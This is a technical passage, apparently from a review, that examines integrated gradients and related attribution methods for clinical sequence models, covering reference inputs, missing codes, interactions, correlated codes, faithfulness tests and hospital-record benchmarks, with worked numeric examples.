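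A reference that resembles a patient's real value hides that value's contribution. The median in these data comes from people in intensive care. If a raised marker of kidney function is typical there, a patient with that raised value gets a score of zero for it, because x_it is zero however large the gradient is.

A normal result can score zero in the same way. Suppose a model's output includes the term k², where k is the rescaled potassium level, so both low and high potassium raise the risk. A patient with k = 0 has the safest level, but this result scores zero because the median reference is also k = 0. It would score −1 if the reference were a patient at k = 1 or k = −1.

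Expected gradients, the method that Rupp and colleagues adapted for patient records, removes the dependence on a single reference. It calculates integrated gradients with many real patients as references and averages the results:

EG_i(x) = average over reference patients x′ of IG_i(x, x′)

The scores add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the reference patients. With three reference patients at k = −1, 0 and 1, the safe potassium level scores −0.67.

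The choice of reference patients now matters instead. In the diabetes example, the patient has both diabetes and weight loss. Suppose that in the general population 70% of people have neither code, 20% have only diabetes, 8% have only weight loss and 2% have both. In a diabetes clinic, suppose that 90% have only diabetes and 10% have both. The scores on the logit scale are:

| Reference | Diabetes | Weight loss | Sum |
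|---|---|---|---|
| Empty history | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| General population | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Diabetes clinic | 0.00 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Diabetes scores zero when the clinic's patients serve as references, because they all have it, even though it raises this patient's logit by 2.5 when weight loss is already in the input. The heart-failure code would also score zero if Rao and colleagues' patients, who all have heart failure, served as references for one another.

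Rupp and colleagues do not say in their account of the method which patients they used as references, which makes one of their conclusions hard to assess. Gender had a small score for their example patient, a woman, and they infer that the model would make similar predictions for a person of another gender. But about half of the people in their cancer cohort are women. If the references came from that cohort, about half would also be women, and those references would contribute exactly zero to the gender score. Changing the gender token and running the model again would be a more direct test.

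Expected gradients also has a problem specific to sequences, because it compares entries by position. If the third entry is heart failure in a patient's record and a cataract in a reference patient's record, the score for heart failure measures the effect of having it instead of a cataract. The two are compared only because both are third. Averaging over many references reduces the influence of each such pairing, but the method still pairs entries by position.

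*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) deals with a version of this alignment problem. Getnet and colleagues recorded electrocardiograms from 54 volunteers during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network to identify the activity. Their reference is a recording of the person sitting. They rejected an all-zero reference because no living heart produces such a trace, and because cardiologists look for deviations from a normal one. However, two recordings can start at different moments in the heartbeat, so a peak in one may fall opposite a flat stretch in the other and produce a spurious score. They therefore shift the sitting trace by up to one heartbeat until it matches the target recording as closely as possible.

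Getnet and colleagues illustrate the effect of misalignment with two recordings of running, but they do not measure whether their reference gives more accurate scores than zeros. Their results also show how a realistic reference can shape a finding. The tall spike in each heartbeat consistently received low scores, while the smaller P and T waves before and after it received high ones. They explain that exercise changes the spike least. But after alignment, the spikes in the input and reference largely coincide, so the difference between them is small there and the scores tend to be low. The network might still rely on the spike to locate the other waves. The reference activity, sitting, is also one of the seven activities, so the scores show why the network recognised walking rather than sitting. Another reference activity could give a different pattern.

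Coded histories have no heartbeat to align them by. One could instead match reference patients to the patient by age, number of visits or length of record, but the explanation would then omit the contribution of whatever they were matched on.

### Codes that are missing from the record

A code that is absent from the record has no token, so there is nothing to which the method could assign a score. But the absence can still affect the prediction. Suppose a model calculates

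logit = −0.2 − 0.8s

where s is 1 if the patient takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A patient who takes one gets a score of −0.8 for it. A patient who doesn't has the same logit as the empty reference history, −0.2, so there is no difference to explain. A doctor might reasonably want to know that the second patient's risk is higher for lack of a statin, but no entry in that patient's list can show it.

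Clinical data often omit entries by design. BiPETE, for example, receives only the laboratory results that the laboratory flagged as abnormal, so it cannot distinguish a normal result from a test that nobody ordered. Zhang and colleagues gave their network separate inputs that record whether each measurement was present. Removing these inputs lowered the area under the ROC curve for predicting death from 0.867 to 0.858. This area is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. But their reference patient had the same measurements taken at the same times, so the presence of a measurement could not receive its own score.

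Using real patients as references can solve the problem when each code has a fixed place in the input. If someone with diabetes but no weight loss is compared with the general population in the earlier example, the missing weight loss gets a score of −0.22, because some of the reference patients have lost weight. A sequence has no place reserved for weight loss, so its effect would be assigned to whichever of the patient's tokens is in the position that weight loss occupies in the reference patient's sequence.

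### What happens to the dates

BiPETE's reference replaces every code with padding but leaves each token at its original visit and date. The network represents the order of the visits by adding a vector to each token. It represents the dates in the attention mechanism by rotating the token vectors by angles that depend on how many days before the latest visit each entry falls. *BiPETE* reports keeping the order and dates to make scores consistent across patients whose histories differ in length and timing. Each code is then compared with padding at the same point in time, so the scores divide up the effect of the codes given the timing of the patient's visits.

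The timing of visits receives no score of its own, although codes whose effect depends on timing do receive the joint effect. Suppose one patient had twelve visits in 15 months and another had three. If frequent visits alone raise the predicted risk, the first patient's reference output is already higher, and the codes' scores account only for the remainder. This omission may be large. In patients with depression, the area under the ROC curve was 88.3% when the model was given only the order of the visits and 96.5% when it was also given the number of days between them. An auditor couldn't use BiPETE's scores to find out why the dates help so much.

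The explanation could include the timing of events if timing were removed from the reference. For visit order, this means setting the vectors that encode it to zero in the reference, so that each token's score covers both what happened and when in the sequence it happened. The vectors along the path would then be even less like real inputs, since a token halfway along would have half a code and half a position.

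Removing the dates is harder because the network encodes them by rotating vectors instead of adding a date vector. A researcher could set every interval to zero, but the reference would then be a patient whose entire history happened on one day, which a model might associate with an emergency. The path to the real record would pass through the same history compressed into a quarter or half of the actual time. A patient could at least have such histories, and the scores would measure the effect of spreading the events out.

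Two studies may both report a zero reference and still differ in whether their scores include the effect of timing. Du and colleagues' network also receives dates through its attention mechanism, so setting the token embeddings to zero does not by itself remove the dates. But in a model that adds an age vector to each code, a reference of all zeros removes the age as well.

### Which output to divide

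The researcher also chooses the output F. For a model that predicts one event, F can be the logit or the probability. Zhang and colleagues use the predicted probability. *BiPETE* does not specify which it uses. The choice changes the size of each patient's scores, and therefore how much each patient counts in an average.

Scores computed from a raw logit can mislead when a model predicts more than two outcomes. One of Du and colleagues' models distinguishes patients whose asthma stays controlled, those who develop symptoms and those who have an exacerbation. Such models usually compute one logit for each outcome and convert the three logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. A code that raised all three logits by 1 would score +1 for exacerbation without changing any probability. Applying the method to the probability, or to the difference between two logits,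 avoids this.

A survival model outputs a whole survival curve S(t), while integrated gradients needs a single number. The usual solution is to fix a horizon and explain the risk 1 − S(t) at that point. The horizon can reverse the order of the codes. Suppose that

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and that the cumulative hazard H(t) rises by 0.005 a month for everyone. Heart failure adds another 0.005 a month, and a recent pneumonia adds 0.01 a month for the first six months only. For a patient with both, compared with a patient who has neither, the scores for the risk of death within six months are 0.056 for pneumonia and 0.028 for heart failure. For death within 36 months, they are 0.045 for pneumonia and 0.134 for heart failure. Both rankings are correct, since pneumonia matters more in the short run and heart failure matters more in the long run.

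Explaining S(t) instead of the risk reverses every sign, so a code that raises the risk gets a negative score. A researcher who doesn't want to choose a horizon can explain the area under S(t), which is the expected time alive during the period. By linearity, a code's score for this area is the area under the curve of its scores over time. But this single total wouldn't show that pneumonia's effect came early.

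### Paths for discrete tokens

Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients keeps the reference input but replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. It builds the path backwards, from the word to the reference. At each step it searches the current word's neighbours for an anchor, such as the one that needs the smallest adjustment to lie between the original word and the reference in every dimension. It then adjusts the anchor's values in any dimensions that fall outside this range and continues from the anchor. In a medical vocabulary, the path from heart failure to padding might pass close to cardiomyopathy and hypertension.

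For one network trained on film reviews, this reduced the average distance between the points on the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229, though the points still do not coincide with real words. Completeness still holds in theory, but adding steps no longer fixes numerical error, because it produces a different and longer path. Sanyal and Ren found that the completeness gap grew when they added steps. They had to insert extra points halfway between the existing ones instead, and doing this three times reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theoretical case for the straight line also no longer applies. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) stays closer to the original method by first marking evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for real words near each of them.

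The evidence that unrealistic points are the main problem is weak. Sanyal and Ren used padding as the reference, and their discretized path beat the straight line of integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset. Enguehard repeated the comparison with padding and with the mask token. On the test that removes the highest-scoring words, the discretized path did better than the straight line in all nine combinations with padding, but worse in all nine with the mask token. Its advantage therefore depended on a poor reference. However, these were all models of English film reviews, and a medical vocabulary with tens of thousands of codes may behave differently.

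Enguehard thinks moving all the tokens at once is the greater problem. Even if each intermediate token resembled a real code, together they could describe an entirely different patient. His sequential integrated gradients moves each token in turn from the mask to its real value and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. The moving token still passes through vectors that match no code, but its context is always real. With mask references, this method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations on the same test.

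Sequential integrated gradients loses completeness for the sequence as a whole, because each token has its own reference input and the scores no longer divide one common total. In Enguehard's comparison on one network with 50 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients. In the diabetes example, with an absent code in place of the mask, the sequential scores are 2.5 and 3.0, the same as those from deletion.

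Enguehard shows that in sequential integrated gradients, the scores for all the dimensions of one token add up to F(x) − F(x̄), where x̄ is the same sequence with only that token masked. He then divides the totals by a common factor, which leaves their order within the sequence unchanged. F(x) − F(x̄) can be computed without gradients, by running the model once on each sequence. At the level of whole tokens, the method therefore approximates masking each token in turn, so its good results on a test that removes words are less surprising.

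The calculation takes a lot of computing because the number of gradients grows with the length of the sequence. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain 2,000 long reviews for each of two networks. For a patient history of 512 tokens, 50 steps per token would take 25,600 gradient calculations. Masking the tokens one at a time would take 513 runs of the model and would give the same totals without integration error.

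## What do the axioms leave unsaid about the model?

If a researcher chooses a reference input and an output and computes the scores without numerical error, the scores satisfy all the axioms. They can still leave basic questions about the model unanswered, and a model with a single input is enough to show why.

### Two models of one laboratory value

Let the input be blood urea nitrogen, the marker of kidney function. The reference value is 20 mg/dL and the patient's result is 60. Rescale the result so that x = 0 at 20 and x = 1 at 60, and compare two models:

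model A: logit = −3 + x

model B: logit = −3 + x + 4x(1 − x)

| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, change in logit from the reference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model B, change in logit from the reference | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

At 60, both logits are 1 higher than at the reference. Each model has only one input, so completeness requires that input's score to be 1 in both. But the slope at the patient's value is 1 in model A and −3 in model B. If the result improved from 60 to 50, the logit would fall by 0.25 in model A and rise by 0.5 in model B. A curve like B's is plausible, since doctors who treat patients more aggressively above some threshold could produce one.

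Integrated gradients uses the gradient at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. In model B, the gradient starts at 5, falls steadily to −3 and averages 1. The score reflects only this average, and every other complete method would have to give the same score.

A score of zero is just as ambiguous. If model B had only the term 4x(1 − x), the patient's score would be 0 even though the slope at 60 would be −4. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero for any input the model ignores, but an input that scores zero may still affect the model's output.

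### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this ambiguity remains in models with many inputs, even though the axioms have more to constrain there. Their result covers any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the reference can also be an average over many inputs. Linearity, as the proof uses it, means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. For such a model, an input's score is its function's value for the patient minus its value at the reference, so the function's behavior between those two points doesn't affect the score.

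The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" class of possible models. Roughly, for any behaviour of the output near the patient, the class must contain a model that behaves that way there and makes up the difference somewhere between that neighbourhood and the reference. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition, so almost any behaviour near the patient is compatible with the same scores, as in models A and B.

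The theorem treats reading the scores as a diagnostic test. A reader uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model, for example that a slightly lower blood urea nitrogen would lower the predicted risk, or would raise it. In the worst case over the class of models, the sensitivity and specificity of the reader's decision rule add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

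The theorem applies to several questions that people commonly use scores to answer. One is how the output responds to changes near the patient's actual values. Another is what change would move the prediction in the desired direction, which is called recourse. A third is whether the model depends on a spurious input, such as the brand of the laboratory's analyser, for this prediction.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from scores that are complete and linear, but later papers have misstated it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But integrated gradients is both complete and linear. The theorem also does not show that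 the scores mislead in every trained network, because it concerns the worst model in the class. A reader who knows that the network's output rises steadily with blood urea nitrogen can rule out model B, and the proof no longer applies to that input.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorems for inputs that vary continuously, whereas a code is either present or absent. A similar ambiguity arises with codes, however. Suppose two models estimate the risk of death from a heart-failure code h and a bisoprolol code b:

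model C: logit = −4 + h + b

model D: logit = −4 + 3h + 3b − 4hb

| Codes in the record | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −4 |
| Heart failure only | −3 | −1 |
| Bisoprolol only | −3 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

For a patient with both codes and an empty reference history, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each code a score of 1 in both models. Removing bisoprolol from the record lowers the predicted risk from 12% to 5% in model C but raises it to 27% in model D, perhaps because untreated heart failure was so dangerous in its training data. A doctor who saw +1 for bisoprolol could not tell which model had produced it.

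### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the question and then run the model as often as needed to answer it. They find that this simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For example, comparing the model's outputs at blood urea nitrogen values of 50, 55, 65 and 70 shows how the predicted risk responds near 60. Deleting the bisoprolol code and running the model once more shows whether the code raises or lowers this patient's predicted risk.

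It is hard to define a change to a patient's history. If blood urea nitrogen is lowered, the researcher has to decide whether to lower creatinine, another kidney marker that usually moves with it. Deleting a code could mean leaving a gap, inserting a mask token or closing up the sequence. Contribution scores involve the same decisions, because the reference input and path imply some answer to them, but a researcher who uses the default settings may never notice having made one.

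The best defence of attribution starts from the same idea. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, ask how well a set of scores predicts the effect of some specified change to the input. They measure the error as

infidelity = average over changes I of (I·Φ − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

where Φ holds one number per input, I·Φ is the change in output that these numbers predict, and the bracket is the actual change. Which Φ is best depends on the changes of interest. For tiny changes to one input at a time it is the gradient. For the removal of one whole input at a time, the best scores are those from deletion, and for removing random groups of inputs with suitable weights, they are Shapley values. If the only change of interest is the jump from the patient all the way to the reference, any complete method has zero error.

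The integrated gradients scores therefore add up to exactly the difference between the model's output for the whole record and its output for the reference. This is only a weak defence of the method, because assigning the entire difference to the patient's oldest code would also give the correct total.

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution, provided researchers report the assumptions behind it. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes no sense, because each relies on a different definition of importance. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist. If researchers reported their assumptions, a reader would know that the reference for blood urea nitrogen was 20, and therefore that a score of 1 compares 60 with 20, but this would not help the reader distinguish model A from model B.

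A researcher could also query only the codes with the highest scores. This saves work if the aim is to find some codes that matter, but it is risky in an audit, because a code can score close to zero even when removing it has a large effect. For example, if the formula for model D were −4 + 2h + 2b − 4hb, both codes would score 0 in a patient who has both, yet deleting either one would raise the logit by 2.

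### Interactions that the scores divide but do not report

Models C and D differ because the two codes interact in D. Integrated gradients gives half of the interaction to each code, as in the example of diabetes and weight loss, and the resulting scores don't show that the codes interact.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, illustrate this with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, the inputs cancel out and the output returns to its reference level. Both scores are then zero, the same as when neither input is on. Their method, Integrated Hessians, separates the two cases by applying integrated gradients twice. The score of input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can ask how much input j contributed to it. For two different inputs the answer is

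Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes. Subtracting all of a code's interactions from its ordinary score leaves what Janizek and colleagues call its main effect. The main effects and interactions together add up to F(x) − F(x′).

In model C the second derivative is zero, so there is no interaction and each main effect is 1. In model D it is −4 everywhere and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ is −1 in each direction. Each code's main effect is then 1 − (−1) = 2. The method distinguishes the models, but its two interaction terms sum to −2, only half of the −4 in the formula. The other half is included in the main effects, which is why each is 2 rather than the 3 that either code adds on its own. The four outputs in the table give the full interaction directly: −2 − (−1)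 − (−1) + (−4) = −4.

Janizek and colleagues tried the method on 12,362 measurements of how cancer cells from leukaemia patients responded to pairs of drugs. The drug venetoclax ranked as the most important input by the ordinary scores, but its score varied a lot from sample to sample. A strong negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin, partly explained this variation, and external data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their separate effects would suggest. Such a finding would interest people who study medicines in patient records.

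ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the interactions, which doesn't require retraining. Long histories are a harder problem. A history of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs, and few clinicians could read a list that long. *SmoothHess* (2023), which proposes another interaction method for ReLU networks, describes the computation needed to handle all pairs as a problem for every method of this kind. A table of pairs also has no separate entry for an effect that appears only when three codes occur together.

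### Codes that duplicate each other

Medical records repeat themselves. A hospital may enter heart failure under one ICD-10 code and a general practice under a neighbouring one, and a prescription for metformin is nearly another way of recording type 2 diabetes. Suppose that every patient in the training data has either both diabetes and metformin or neither, and that the model includes the terms

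a × diabetes + (2 − a) × metformin

Any value of *a* gives the same prediction for every patient in the data. Training ends at one of these values, and which one may depend on the network's random initial weights.

| a | Score for diabetes | Score for metformin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Each of the three rows is faithful to a different model. Implementation invariance doesn't require the scores to agree, because the models would give different outputs for a patient with only one of the codes. But a reader who saw only the last row might conclude that the network had learned that metformin is beneficial. The split also affects rankings. A heart-failure code with a score of 1.5 would rank above both codes in the first row and below diabetes in the other two. In this example, adding the two scores gives a stable total, so a researcher who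 knows which codes duplicate each other can report them as a group. But some of these groups will be hard to spot among tens of thousands of codes.

Caraker and colleagues show that if equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and place every input above or below every other. They report that retraining with a new random seed made rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their survey used SHAP with tree-based models, so the percentage may not apply to clinical sequence models. They also stress that SHAP computes the correct values for each model.

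Their solution is to average the importance of each input over at least 25 retrained models, so that interchangeable inputs tie. This is a sensible way to study what the data can support, but a hospital uses one model. An auditor who wants to know what happens when the metformin code is missing needs that model's value of a, even if chance determined it.

Retraining changes the scores of neural networks as well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared attribution maps from models that differed only in their random seed. All the models performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect better agreement, but that axiom applies only to models that give the same output for every possible input, and two training runs rarely produce such models. The low correlation is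 still a problem for anyone who wants to discover features of disease from a single trained network.

A model can also use an input that has no association with the outcome, because that input is correlated with another one. For example, a blood marker may rise with both a disease and dehydration, while a second test measures only dehydration. A good model subtracts the second result from the first to isolate the effect of the disease. The second test then gets a nonzero score, although patients with and without the disease have the same results on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists integrated gradients, SHAP and deletion-like tests among the methods that assign them importance. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the test, but it isn't evidence that dehydration is linked to the disease.

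### When the sign shows a direction

Readers often care most about the sign of a contribution score. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) define when that sign is reliable. A method is locally qualitatively faithful if a positive score means that slightly raising the input would raise the output and slightly lowering it would lower the output, and a negative score means the reverse. It is globally faithful if this holds over the input's whole range.

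No method can be globally faithful to a model whose output rises with an input over part of its range and falls over another. Potyka and colleagues use the probability 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), which is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1. Starting from −0.5, a small increase in x lowers the output and a large one raises it, so neither a positive nor a negative score describes both changes correctly. They expect such curves in medicine, where low and high blood pressure can both be warning signs.

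A score can be locally faithful, but Potyka and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable model, such a score never has the opposite sign to the gradient at the patient's value. Integrated gradients violates this in model B, where its score is +1 and the gradient is −3. Potyka and colleagues recommend the plain gradient for continuous inputs. They accept that it vanishes where the curve is flat, since small changes have little effect there.

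Even in a well-behaved model, the sign of an integrated gradient doesn't show on its own whether risk rises or falls with a feature, because the sign also depends on whether the patient's value is above or below the reference. If risk falls as sodium rises and a patient's sodium is below the reference, the average gradient and the difference from the reference are both negative, so the score is positive.

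After this translation, the sign is correct whenever the output is monotonic in the input, meaning that raising the input always moves the output in the same direction, if at all, whatever the other inputs are. All the gradients along the path then have the same sign, and so does their average. Engineers can build networks that are monotonic in chosen inputs, but ordinary recurrent networks and transformers are not guaranteed to be.

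For a code, the natural equivalent is that adding it to a record never lowers the output, whatever else the record contains. Bisoprolol fails this condition in model D, because it raises the logit by 3 on its own and lowers it by 1 in a patient with heart failure. Checking real records is not enough, however, because integrated gradients also depends on the points between them. Suppose that

logit = −3 + d + 12d(1 − d)w

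where d and w again stand for diabetes and weight loss. In real records d is 0 or 1, so the last term vanishes. Diabetes always raises the logit by 1 and weight loss never has any effect. Along the straight path from an empty history to a patient with both codes, though, the last term is active, and the scores come out as −1 for diabetes and +2 for weight loss. They add up to the correct total of 1, while the sign for diabetes is wrong and the higher score belongs to a code that changes no real patient's prediction.

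## Do the scores for a single patient pass tests of faithfulness?

The misleading scores so far came from formulas built to produce them. It is hard to find out how often trained clinical networks give misleading scores, because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. Researchers therefore test scores indirectly, by changing the patient's record or the network and checking whether the output or the scores change as expected if the scores were faithful.

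### Deleting codes and keeping codes

Two common tests come from research on language. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them for networks that classify documents. Let R be the set of entries with the highest scores, and F the probability that the scores explain. Then

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(R alone)

If the scores are faithful, deleting R should lower the probability sharply (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only R should barely change it (low sufficiency).

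In the example of diabetes and weight loss, the patient with both codes has a 0.378 probability of cancer. Weight loss has the higher contribution score, so R contains only that code. Deleting it lowers the probability to 0.029, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.348. Keeping it alone lowers the probability to 0.047, which gives a sufficiency of 0.330. This is poor, because the high risk depends on having both codes. If the codes instead duplicate each other, as in the formula −4 + 3d + 3w − 3dw, the probability is 0.269 with either code or both, so both measures are zero. The chosen code is then sufficient, but it fails the test of comprehensiveness because the other code alone gives the same probability.

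The results also depend on how many entries R contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and repeat the test with random scores as a control. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for the plain gradient and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the input. Of the three methods, attention agreed best with the passages that human readers had marked as supporting each verdict, and LIME agreed worst, so the most plausible scores were the least faithful on this test.

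Both measures use only the order of the scores, so doubling the highest score or shrinking all the others towards zero would not change the results.

### Testing the size of the scores

Infidelity, the measure from Yeh and colleagues introduced earlier, does test the size. Applied to deletions, it treats the sum of the deleted codes' scores as a prediction of how far the output will fall, and averages the squared errors. For the patient with diabetes and weight loss, the predictions on the logit scale are:

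| Codes deleted | Actual fall | Predicted by integrated gradients | Predicted by deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight loss | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If all three deletions count equally, infidelity is 0.67 for integrated gradients and 1.33 for the deletion scores. If only the single deletions count, it is 1 for integrated gradients and 0 for the deletion scores.

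Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity for image networks by removing square patches from the images. On small colour photographs, integrating along a path did little to help predict the effect of removing a patch. Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 16.03, compared with 15.99 for the plain gradient multiplied by the input and 2.27 for the scores that they had optimised for these removals. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did somewhat better than the gradient, with 1.88 against 2.38, but SHAP had 1.20.

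In a randomisation check, the researcher replaces some of the network's trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the scores and compares them with the originals. If the scores hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and co-authors introduced this check in 2018, and Yeh and colleagues later applied it by randomising the last layer of an image network. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.18, which they count as a pass. When they took absolute values of the scores first, the correlation was 0.61.

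Absolute values may do worse because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the distance between an input and its reference value. Randomising the last layer changes the average gradient, often including its sign, but not the distance. An input far from its reference can therefore keep a large absolute score whatever the network has learned. The same could happen in a patient history whose codes have embeddings of very different lengths, which is another reason for caution about the absolute sums that Rupp and colleagues used. Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that drew new random scores for every network would also pass.

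Researchers can sometimes build a network for which they nearly know what the scores should show. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish pictures of birds from pictures of frogs, each with a caption beside it. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption, which the researchers confirmed by testing each network with only one of the two. Sixteen people then looked at the scores and guessed which part the network was using. With integrated gradients, they were right in 53% of 32 answers, about what coin tosses would give. With scores optimised for low infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. This advantage is partly built in, because the optimised scores came from removing exactly the two parts that people had to choose between.

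### Records that no patient has

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity all measure how the network responds to records with parts removed, and some of these records resemble nothing in the training data. If every patient in the data has both diabetes and metformin or neither, deleting diabetes creates a patient who takes metformin for no recorded reason. In the earlier formula a × diabetes + (2 − a) × metformin, this deletion lowers the logit by a, whose value may have been set by chance during training. The tests correctly measure the network's response to the altered record, but that response may have little to do with how the network distinguishes real patients.

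Sufficiency tests create even stranger records, because keeping the top 1% of a 512-token history leaves about five codes, perhaps from visits ten years apart. Some deletions produce believable histories, since many real patients have short records and doctors often fail to enter a code. But a network may have learned that short records belong to healthy people, in which case deleting almost any codes would lower the predicted risk. Comparing the result with random deletion of the same number of entries helps account for this.

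Deletion tests are uninformative if the network treats inputs with deletions differently from complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure to the model that detects the kind of input, such as a complete text or one with words removed, and adjusts the output accordingly. On a set of medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on complete texts. A hospital would have no reason to add such a detector to its model, but the result shows that high comprehensiveness need not come from good scores.

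Retraining the network on records with the same entries removed would make the altered records similar to its training data. DeYoung and colleagues mention a procedure of this kind, called ROAR, but their own tests keep the existing network. Retraining would test a new network, which may have learned to use metformin in place of diabetes, but a hospital needs to know about the network it already has.

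### A comparison on hospital records

Fan and colleagues list four earlier clinical benchmarks of attribution methods, and object that these concentrated on older methods such as LIME and SHAP. One of the four is by Brankovic and co-authors (2024), whose title calls the most popular methods "untrustworthy but could be useful". That benchmark covered several prediction tasks, but according to Fan and colleagues it did not compare methods across combinations of task and model, and its code was not public.

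Their own study uses PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical models, and MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They trained three networks on diagnosis codes and laboratory results: StageNet, which is recurrent, a transformer, and StageNet with an added attention layer. Each network performed three tasks, predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. This gave nine pairs of network and task. For each pair, they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with several methods, including integrated gradients with 50 steps, and ranked the methods by

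comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

| Compared with | Pairs in which integrated gradients scored higher |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 9 of 9 |
| LIME | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLift | 8 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method adapted to attention | 8 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7 of 9 |
| Chefer method | 2 of 6 |

The Chefer method weights a network's attention by its gradients, so it works only for the six pairs that involve attention. It beat integrated gradients in four of them and was about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues recommend it for networks with attention and consider integrated gradients worth the computing time for networks without it. They advise against LIME and SHAP, partly because explaining all 137,778 samples for predicting death would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP.

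Integrated gradients beat random scores in all nine pairs. This is real evidence because other methods sometimes lost to random scores, LIME and DeepLift in three pairs each and GIM in two. The integrated gradients ranking of the entries therefore contains some information about what these networks use. But a count of wins does not show how large the lead was, and the best of seven rankings can still be poor. An average over 1,000 samples would also hardly change if one patient's top-ranked code really belonged in tenth place.

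The quality of the networks also varied. The transformer predicted length of stay correctly 24% of the time, and StageNet 59%. On ketoacidosis, which is rare, all three networks had accuracies above 99% but F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.06 and 0.17, so they must have predicted "no ketoacidosis" for nearly everyone. If the test used the probability of the predicted outcome, as DeYoung and colleagues do, it mostly examined explanations for predictions of no ketoacidosis. A doctor is more likely to want an explanation for the few patients with a high predicted risk, and the average could hide poor scores for them.

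### Effects that cancel

Deletion tests can also favour a worse method when some entries raise the risk and others lower it. Suppose the invented 69-year-old woman's scores are exactly right and each code has a separate effect on the logit. Her three largest scores by absolute size are +0.9 for heart failure, +0.7 for pneumonia and −0.3 for asthma. Deleting all three lowers the logit by 1.3. A worse method might rank diabetes, at +0.2, above asthma. Deleting its top three codes would lower the logit by 1.8, so it would appear more faithful even though diabetes has a smaller effect than asthma.

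Jang and colleagues think that this has made researchers underestimate integrated gradients, because many newer methods give scores without signs and tend to select entries that all push the same way. They propose deleting entries one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adding up the size of every change. Their measure, the cumulative prediction difference, is

CPD = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

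where x_k is the record after the first k deletions and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the outcome probabilities. Higher values are better. In the woman's case, the corresponding sums on the logit scale would be 1.9 for the correct choice and 1.8 for the worse one. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-scoring entries first, and there small changes are better.

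They tested both measures on 22,988 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database. A recurrent network used 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours to predict death in hospital. One older test masks 10% of the measurements at once and counts how many predictions stay the same, so a lower figure is better.

| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD after 50 deletions |
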